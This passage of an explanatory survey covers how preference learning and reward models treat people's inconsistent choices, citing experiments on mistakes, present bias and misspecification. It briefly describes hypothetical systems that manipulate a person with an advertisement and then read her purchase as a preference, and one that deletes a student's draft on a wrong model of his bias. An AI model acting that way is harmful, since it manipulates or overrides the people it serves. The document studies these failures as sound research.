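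Even if the conjecture is false, and the shortest program for human behaviour does consist of a set of values and a list of biases, the main difficulty remains. The realistic explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, so favouring simpler explanations still wouldn't distinguish it from them or from its own reversal. Failing to rule out the reversal is more worrying, because a system that adopted it would work against everything the person valued.

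Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table. But someone could still spread the complexity between them by dividing the man's life into two sets of situations and treating him as indifferent in one and as a perfect maximiser in the other.

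### Normative assumptions

The system lacks a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a mistake or a value. Behaviour alone cannot establish such a premise. Examples include "people choose better options more often", any model of a particular bias, and "a man who pays for a course to stop smoking wants to stop". Even the last has to be assumed, because paying for the course is another action, and the minimiser model fits it as well as it fits his smoking.

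Even looking inside a person's head may not show which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one hand can beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if he has it. She calls his bet. She might want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the winning hand. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

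An observer could tell the two explanations apart from Alice's reasoning, because in one case she calculates the odds from the cards and in the other she reads Bob's behaviour. But the observer would first have to know which process in her brain stands for "the chance that I win", and that requires an assumption about meaning. The observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. People would settle it this way in practice, but this assumes that she acts on her wishes when she has full information.

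People judge which of one another's choices are mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions which they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer the rest. Their theorem implies that somebody has to choose the assumptions, but not that all assumptions are equally good.

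### Respecting only the choices that agree

Economists face a version of this problem when they judge whether a policy benefits people who choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that makes no claim about hidden values. Under this rule, X is better for a person than Y if she never chooses Y when X is available, in any of the circumstances that count. The circumstances include what they call ancillary conditions, such as when she decides, how the options are ordered or whether there is a default. These conditions may affect what she chooses, but the economist doesn't treat them as part of what she gets.

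Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing, and that his ranking depends on when he decides:

| Time of decision | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning, for that evening | Gum | Nothing | Cigarette |
| In the evening | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |

He always picks something when he could have gum, so gum is better for him than nothing. The cigarette can't be ranked against either, because he picks it in the evening and rejects it in the morning. A system that followed the rule could offer him gum on an evening when he would otherwise have nothing, but it would have no basis for replacing his cigarette with gum or his gum with a cigarette.

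The rule settles more cases when the conflicts are small. Suppose a shopper will pay up to $10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number, and up to $20 after seeing a high one. At $8, buying is better for her, since she would buy the wine after seeing either number. At $25, not buying is better, since she would turn it down after seeing either. The rule gives no answer only between $10 and $20, and that range shrinks as the effect of the number shrinks.

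Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also handle preference reversals. The student from the 1971 experiments chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, at 500 points or more, against 400 for the safe bet. If his prices are accurate, his preferences form a circle: he would take the long shot over 450 points, 450 points over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces such a circle, provided the economist also knows what he would pick with all three on offer. If he would pick the safe bet, the rule ranks the safe bet above the long shot and the long shot above 450 points. It leaves the safe bet and the 450 points unranked, because he picks each at least once when the other is available.

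The rule's main attraction is that it never ranks another option on the menu above the one a person picked in a circumstance that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks a pair that theirs leaves unranked. The drawback is that the rule gives no guidance in exactly the cases where someone might want help, such as the smoker's evenings.

Random error creates a further difficulty because the rule ranks X above Y only if a person *never* chooses Y when X is available. A single slip therefore leaves the pair unranked. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people have some chance of picking every option, so a long enough record would leave nothing ranked. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by starting from what a person is willing to choose in each circumstance, so someone must already have removed the noise.

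The rule also needs a normative assumption about which circumstances count. One could exclude the smoker's evening choices because temptation distorts them, or his morning choices because he can't appreciate the pleasure of a cigarette so far in advance. Bernheim and Rangel describe both arguments in a similar case and conclude that choice patterns can't settle which is right. Counting every conceivable circumstance would not be neutral either. They acknowledge that it might make the rule useless, because so many choices would conflict, and that an economist would have to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could show someone a manipulative advertisement and then conclude from her purchase that she likes the product.

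### Recovering the preferences a person would have without error

Many behavioural economists want a complete ranking of a person's options. They assume that she has consistent preferences but makes errors when choosing, so they model the errors and correct for them. Suppose a woman pays $5 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and they model her as treating the 1% chance as if it were 5%. After the correction, they value the ticket at $1. This helps her if she misjudged the odds, but if she paid the other $4 for the pleasure of hoping to win, the correction leaves out something she values.

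This method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the shell's errors reveals what the agent wants. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake comes first on the counter, and fruit when the fruit comes first. With perfect information, attention and self-control, he would know that the order has no effect on taste or health, but he might still want cake more when he sees it first. There would then be no error of reasoning to correct, and no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

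In their argument about planners, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function and show that behaviour cannot identify it. Infante and colleagues go further, suggesting that there may be no single consistent set of preferences to identify. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in inferring well-being from choices, and prefers to define welfare by choice itself.

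The objection is strong against corrections meant only to make someone consistent, but weaker when the person would recognise the error. A diner with a nut allergy who misreads a label and takes the wrong cake has made a mistake by his own standards, and will say so when shown the label. Asking the people who made the choices may therefore be another way to find the missing standard.

### Asking people which choice was the mistake

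Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. They first showed participants general rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity, using coloured circles in place of mathematics. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them, possibly for real money, or make the choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries in 33 problems, many of which previous researchers had used to make people break the rules. Finally, whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both, or do neither.

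Between 82% and 90% of participants endorsed each of the six rules. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, you pick C over A". About 10% endorsed these. But participants were no more likely to follow the rules they endorsed. They broke rules they had endorsed 30% of the time and rules they had not endorsed 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

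This is what they did when they saw the conflicts:

| Rule | Conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, you pick A from A and B | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Consistency: you make the same choice when a pair comes up again | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
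| Dominance: you pick a lottery that gives better chances throughout | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change your choice | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share doesn't change your choice | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

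In the few remaining cases, participants made some other combination of changes. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices and the 13% as mistaken endorsements. They assume that a revised decision is a better guide to what a person wants because she makes it with more information. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but a participant may also revise because the screen makes inconsistency look like a fault. Participants changed their choices to fit a deliberately unattractive reversed rule in 20% of conflicts, which gives some idea of the size of this effect.

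The 47% is not an estimate of how often people's inconsistent choices are mistakes. The researchers picked lottery problems to produce as many violations as possible, and dominance alone accounts for 41% of the conflicts. Giving each rule equal weight would raise the 47% to 57%. People who never endorsed a rule had no chance to revise, so the 47% also leaves out those most likely to have broken it on purpose.

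It is also unclear why participants left 37% of conflicts unresolved. They may have been tired. They left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, although that difference could easily be due to chance. They may not have understood the explanation. Or they may have wanted to follow the rule in general but make an exception in that case. Because the reason is unknown, a system that enforced the rule for them could override an exception they intended.

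Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its reversed form. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was independence or its reversed form. The revisions therefore provide little evidence that people saw their original violations of independence as mistakes. People who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either.

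The laboratory results also vary between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the original figures and then analysed each rule separately, correcting for participants who appeared many times. Irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only two of the six rules for which people were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than the reversed one. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but the effect was smaller.

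For some of the other rules, there is too little data to show much either way, with only seven conflicts for the reversed consistency rule and eight for reversed branch independence. The evidence against a general effect is better for dominance, where people changed their choices to fit the real rule less often than to fit the reversed one (29% against 44%, though the second figure comes from 16 conflicts). Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to recognise violations of more complicated rules even after an explanation. They also found that 55 of the 86 later papers they reviewed cite the original study as evidence that people see violations as mistakes and will correct them, although the evidence is solid for only two rules.

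Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached a different conclusion. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the real ones look more attractive. They also let participants revise any relevant decision, whether or not it conflicted with a rule, and chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random draw decides which column pays out:

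| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so dominance requires choosing A. Yet someone who picks A and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. She might accept slightly worse odds to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of participants chose the lottery with the worse odds.

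Herweg and colleagues call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person later changes her choices to fit the rule and ends up endorsing it. They call it intentional if she keeps breaking the rule and ends up rejecting it. About a quarter of the behaviour they observed was a violation they could classify this way, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule they tested except dominance.

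The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had endorsed a rule before breaking it, while Herweg and colleagues included people who had rejected the rule from the start and gave them lotteries where breaking it might make sense. Together, the experiments support asking people about particular conflicts instead of treating every inconsistency as an error.

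Asking people also misses some mistakes, because these experiments can only detect those that make someone's choices conflict with a rule. The man who picks a cigarette over nothing every evening breaks none of the six rules, so Nielsen and Rehbeck would have had no conflict to show him.

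## Should a system correct an inconsistency or model it?

A system that learns from an archive of past choices can't ask each person which were mistakes, so it needs a standard way to treat conflicting choices. Present bias is a good test case because its pattern is well known. People give extra weight to what happens now, so they plan one thing and then do another.

Suppose a snack gives a woman 4 units of pleasure now and 6 units of discomfort tomorrow, and she gives every future effect half the weight of a present one. When the snack is in front of her, she values it at 4 − 6/2 = +1. When she decides a day ahead, both effects are in the future, so she values it at (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If her choices are also noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry model, she accepts the snack about 73% of the time in the moment and 27% in advance.

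A designer could treat this record in four ways:

| Treatment | What it assumes | What data it needs | Value it gives the snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the conflict as random error | Her errors follow no pattern | Choices alone | 0 |
| Discard inconsistent answers | Consistent answers are the informative ones | The same question asked more than once | 0 |
| Write a known bias into the model | She has this bias, in this form and strength | Choices, with the time of each decision | −2 |
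| Learn the bias from data | She is biased in the same way across many tasks | Many tasks, plus some outside knowledge of her values or her competence | −2, if it learns the right bias |

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model of choice used for inference and how the person actually chooses. Writing a bias into the model and learning one are both attempts to reduce it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work on both approaches.

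### Fitting the conflict as random error

If the record contains equal numbers of choices made in the moment and in advance, the woman accepts the snack 50% of the time overall. A standard reward model, which ignores when each choice was made, would then assign the snack a value of 0, as if she were indifferent to it, although she is not indifferent in either case. The estimate also depends on how the designer collected the data. If three quarters of the choices were made in the moment, she accepts 62% of the time and the snack's estimated value rises to +0.47.

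Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the time of decision in a case like this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity, instructions and momentary errors are other examples. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. Each context is in effect weighted by how often it occurs, and strong feelings count for no more than weak ones.

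Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, for an average gain of 1.2 units. If everyone votes for what suits them, a response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 below one that doesn't.

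The pooled ranking can be wrong even when the majority agrees with the average. Suppose the woman can have cake, fruit or nothing, and makes 60% of her choices in the moment and 40% in advance. For simplicity, suppose there is no noise.

| | Value in the moment | Value in advance | Average value | Score fitted to the pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 5 | −1 | 2.6 | 1.24 |
| Fruit | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
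| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She picks cake over fruit 60% of the time, cake over nothing 60% of the time, and fruit over nothing every time. In each pair, she usually picks the option with the higher average value. Yet the model ranks fruit first, because fruit wins 70% of its comparisons and cake wins only 60%. If she had only ever chosen between cake and fruit, the model would have ranked cake first.

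Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which pooling does not harm the ranking. If hidden context adds a random amount to each option's value, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the model ranks the options by their average value. Present bias breaks this condition because it changes the value of the snack but not the value of having nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

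The average may not be the right target, though. A rule that averages values lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. Averaging would not help with the snack either, since the average of +1 and −1 is also zero.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons between chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model received no labels showing which standard applied to which comparison. They measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

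| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range; predicting the range did not help by itself. Judging by the low end is a choice to be cautious whenever the standards conflict. That caution is sensible for jailbreaks, but a system that applied it to the woman's choices would withhold anything she sometimes regrets.

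The ranges did show that something was missing from the data. The answers could explain 63% of the variation in the scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined. This percentage doesn't identify the missing factor, and it is useful only when the data include a variety of comparisons. When the snack is the only item, an acceptance rate of 50% fits an average of zero with any range.

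### Discarding inconsistent answers

Developers who suspect that their data contain noise often remove the worst of it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that current practice is to filter out items on which annotators disagree, or to give them less weight. The same idea can be applied to one person. Suppose a system asks the woman about each snack twice, once a day ahead and once in the moment, and keeps only the pairs of answers that agree. If the noise in her two answers is independent, the pairs divide like this:

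| | Accepts in the moment | Refuses in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts in advance | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Refuses in advance | 53.4% | 19.7% |

The filter discards 61% of the pairs, but the system still infers that she is indifferent because the remaining pairs are split evenly between acceptances and refusals. In the discarded pairs, she refused in advance and then accepted more than seven times as often as the reverse. Random error would have made the two equally common, so the filter removed the evidence of bias.

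Removing only one kind of choice does change the result, but the designer then decides the snack's value by choosing which kind to remove. Keeping the advance choices gives the snack a value of −1, and keeping the choices made in the moment gives it +1. Removing people who contradict themselves isn't neutral either, because it leaves a sample with less present bias than the population the system will serve.

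Consistent answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators choosing the more "helpful" answer. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer the same way every time and so pass any consistency check, although they are judging different things. Discarding answers works better for non-attitudes, but a developer can identify those only if the data include repeated questions.

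### Writing a known bias into the model

If the system knows when the woman made each choice and assumes that she halves later effects, it can work backwards. Let g be the pleasure of the snack and c its cost. Her acceptance rates of 73% and 27% correspond to log-odds of +1 and −1, so

g − c/2 = 1 and (g − c)/2 = −1

The solution is g = 4 and c = 6, for a net value of −2. A system that counted today and tomorrow equally would advise her to skip the snack.

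The halving is an assumption that these data can't confirm. If she multiplies later effects by any other fraction β between 0 and 1, the equations still have an exact solution, and the net value is −1/β. That is −4 if β is a quarter and about −1.33 if β is three quarters. A model without any bias fits equally well. Her tastes may depend on the moment, so that the snack is worth +1 to her when it is in front of her and −1 when it is not. In that case there is nothing to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that rival explanations like this always exist. Treating −2 as her real value also requires the normative assumption that tomorrow matters as much as today.

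Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built present bias into a model that infers preferences from routes through a simulated town. People in the model discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. A naive person doesn't foresee that her priorities will change, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and bias are, given the routes a person took.

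In one test, a person ate twice at the donut shop and once at the café, which she reached by a longer route that avoided the donut shop. The model, which allows for present bias, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without present bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The longer route is the main evidence that she prefers the café, since someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to avoid the donut shop. The probability depends on the prior and rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy behaviour less probable in the prior.

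They compared the model with the judgements of human observers. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. This is weak evidence for the model's conclusion. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points and describes it as a 95% interval, but if each observer gave one answer, 7 points is only one standard error. The true figure could easily be below one half.

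Another experiment gives clearer support. When 120 observers knew that the person had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both routes. Other observers without this background, like the model, favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, she might have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Comparing the model with human observers also can't establish that either is right about what a real person wants, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

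This treatment risks assuming the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that assumed present bias might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and could delete his draft so that he could write it again.

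### Learning the bias from data

A system could learn the bias, rather than guess it, from choices where the person's values are already known. Suppose a small loan is worth 2 units to the woman now and costs her 2 tomorrow. Without bias, she would take it half the time. If she takes it 73% of the time, its net value to her when she chooses is 1 unit, so 2 − 2β = 1 and β is one half. The system can then use this β to estimate how much she values the snack, if she is as impatient about food as about money.

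Shah and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people, whose true rewards they could check. The people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types: one optimal, two with hyperbolic discounting, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each type had a version with random noise and one without. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how each type turned rewards into moves, then used it to infer rewards from behaviour.

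Data alone can't separate rewards from biases, so the researchers tried two extra assumptions. One version of the method was given the rewards in 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. The other was given none but started from a network trained to act optimally, on the assumption that people are fairly competent. The researchers scored each version by planning a route with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the best possible reward the route collected. The version with known rewards averaged 89.5% and the other 86.4%. The same kind of network averaged 79.7% under the assumption that people are noisily rational and 67.0% under the assumption that they are perfectly rational.

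Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. For optimal people, an exact planning algorithm that assumed rationality scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far exceeds the benefit of learning the bias, but their results support that conclusion only for people without noise. For all five biased types without noise, the exact algorithm beat both versions of the learning method even though it ignored the bias. When people were noisy but otherwise unbiased, the exact algorithm scored 8.7%, while both versions of the learning method scored over 91%. The comparison omits the obvious competitor, an exact algorithm that also allows for noise.

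Their most useful result for designers concerns prediction. The researchers also measured how well each method predicted people's moves on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the figures for optimal people:

| Method | Share of the best possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, starting from optimal planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
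| Network, starting from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starting from no assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that best predicted people's choices learned almost nothing about what they valued. The exact algorithm's low prediction score is partly an artefact, because several moves are often equally good and it cannot predict which one a person will pick. Even so, a developer who compared these methods by their accuracy on held-out choices, the usual test of a reward model, would have picked the worst one for learning what people value.

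### What a biased person can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational one, if the system models her bias correctly.

The snack example shows why. A second snack might give 1 unit of pleasure now and take away 3 tomorrow. Both snacks have a net value of −2, so a rational woman who makes no errors will refuse both, and an observer will never learn from her choices that she enjoys one far more. A woman who halves later effects values the original snack at +1 and the second at 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. She takes the original and refuses the second, so an observer who knows about her bias can tell the two apart.

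Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. For every kind except one based on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences about preferences than rational behaviour did. They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of her preferences, so her driving revealed almost nothing about them. A driver who planned three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so her driving revealed about half the information needed to identify her preferences.

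The result reverses if the system has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed noisy rationality for people with a systematic bias, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the system had kept its initial guess. For example, a system that sees the woman choose only when the snack is in front of her will become more and more certain that the snack is worth +1, while a system that had learned nothing would still be unsure. Their measure penalises confident errors heavily, so overconfidence explains part of the poor performance.

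In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. The snack example fits this pattern, since the snack's net value is negative for every β below 1.

All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues explain why it is hard to study real people instead. To check an inference about a real person, researchers would need to know her true values. They could learn those only from her behaviour or her reports, and they would need a theory of her biases to interpret either.

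### How much small errors in the model matter

The size of a value can matter as well as its sign. Suppose the modeller uses the hyperbolic formula from Evans and colleagues with k = 1. This also halves effects that are one day away, but it divides effects two days away by three. The woman's acceptance rates then imply that the snack gives 10 units of pleasure and does 18 units of harm, for a net value of −8 instead of −2. Both models fit her choices perfectly. If a friend offers to share the snack with her and she values the company at 3, the total is 1 under the first model, so she should accept, but −5 under the hyperbolic model, so she should refuse.

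Two groups of researchers have studied how large such errors can get, and they reach different conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of their behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof works by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the system observed, and real biases are unlikely to fall so precisely on those actions.

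They then prove a more hopeful result. If the probabilities of people's choices vary smoothly with their rewards, in the technical sense of strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, this condition means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so it doesn't always hold.

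The constant can also be very large. In their bound for people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes, the error in behaviour is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors, meaning the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, the bound is about 36. That is too loose to guarantee much, since a figure of 36 would allow the model to be wildly wrong about how people behave.

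Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank without sudden jumps as the researchers moved the system's model of the players closer to their real behaviour. This was an easy case, because the system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and a single imitation model trained on all ten players together stood in for their real behaviour.

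In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. A small change in value, from +0.01 to −0.01, reverses which action is best, while a much larger one, from 1 to 100, leaves it the same. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how two reward functions rank the possible ways of behaving, regardless of scale.

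Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, the standard noisy models can't guarantee an accurate inference if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. For example, a nearly indifferent person accepts a snack 50.25% of the time if it is worth +0.01 to her, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth −0.01. A tiny disturbance in her behaviour can make one value look like the other, and the measure counts this as the largest possible error. The mistake would do her almost no harm in this example, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that a weaker one might allow some guarantees.

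They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose a system assumes that a person values each day at 90% of the day before. It then can't learn how large a snack's benefit and harm are if they cancel out at that rate. A snack with a benefit of 900 now and a harm of 1,000 tomorrow is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, the same as a snack that does nothing. If the person's real figure is 91%, the snack is worth −10 to her. With large enough stakes, even a tiny error in the discount factor causes a large error in the snack's value.

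Stakes this large are implausible for a snack, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the range of possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the limits don't exclude the person's true values. They leave open whether the results are as sensitive to errors about hyperbolic discounting as they are to errors about exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. An error about how noisy people's choices are is much less serious. In the standard noisy models, assuming the wrong amount of noise rescales all the values but doesn't change their order, provided that the same amount applies to every choice.

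## Do people's statements or their choices predict them better?

Inferring people's values from their choices requires a model of how they choose, and a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value. Asking people what they want avoids this problem, but they may not know, may struggle to put it into words, or may give whichever answer makes them look good.

Researchers compare statements and choices by their reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what researchers want to know, which here is what the person values. The smoker chooses to smoke every evening, so his choices are a reliable measure, but they are a valid one only if he doesn't want to stop.

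Researchers usually measure reliability by correlating people's scores on two occasions. Noise lowers this correlation, but so do real changes in some people's values. Low reliability also limits how strongly one measure can correlate with another. If the noise in two measures is independent, their correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.64 and a choice task with a reliability of 0.36 would correlate at 0.48 at most, even if both measured the same thing.

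### Written instructions against choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in a study of 267 adults in the United States. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the task. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs of lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Each participant's bonus depended on a random draw from their own choices and the agents' predictions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

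The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers varied what each copy knew about the participant and counted how many of her new choices it predicted:

| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
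| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, using a standard economic model in place of Claude | 75% |

Choices therefore predicted people better than their instructions did. The difference is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question per person. Most of the accuracy didn't depend on information about the individual, because an agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time. Giving it the person's choices raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and giving it their instructions instead raised it by 6.

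The economic model gives each person a fixed attitude to risk and assumes random errors with the same logistic form as in the Bradley-Terry model. Its 75% was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%, so the language model does not seem to have captured much in the choices beyond what the simpler model did.

No method could predict every choice, because people vary their answers. Claude used people's earlier choices to predict their later ones, and was right 99% of the time on easy questions but only 69% on hard ones. Ellis and Huang took four of the five hard questions in the first round from experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which most people gave different answers to the same question. The 69% may therefore be close to the best any method could do, but the experiment can't show how close, because the second round used altered questions instead of exact repeats.

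Choices on two questions predicted people as well as the written instructions did, provided that the questions were hard or tested for known departures from economic theory. Two easy questions were not enough. One lottery in an easy pair is plainly better, so nearly everyone picks it, and the choice gives little information about the person. A designer who can ask only a few questions should pick ones that different people answer differently.

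### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude's descriptions of people's preferences predicted 73% of choices, significantly more than the participants' own instructions did. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' instructions averaged 239. Claude used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often as participants did, while participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude.

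This shows that a written description can carry almost as much information as the choices. But Claude wrote its descriptions from the choices, so they are revealed preferences put into words. They don't show that participants knew what they wanted and failed to express it. A participant may have followed a pattern she had never noticed, which she couldn't have described however well she wrote.

The quality of the descriptions matters, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it predicted 71% of choices from the descriptions it wrote, no better than from the participants' own instructions. When they gave it Claude's descriptions instead, it predicted 74%.

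Ellis and Huang also report that the gap between the two agents essentially closes as a participant's instructions become more similar to Claude's description. But in their fitted line, the absolute gap falls only by about half, from 16 percentage points at a similarity of 0 to about 8 at a similarity of 1. Similarity explains only 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

Choices had the greatest advantage over statements for people who departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Under the theory, dividing both chances of winning by four should not change which prize they pursue. Each participant had four opportunities to be inconsistent in this general way, and three quarters were at least once.

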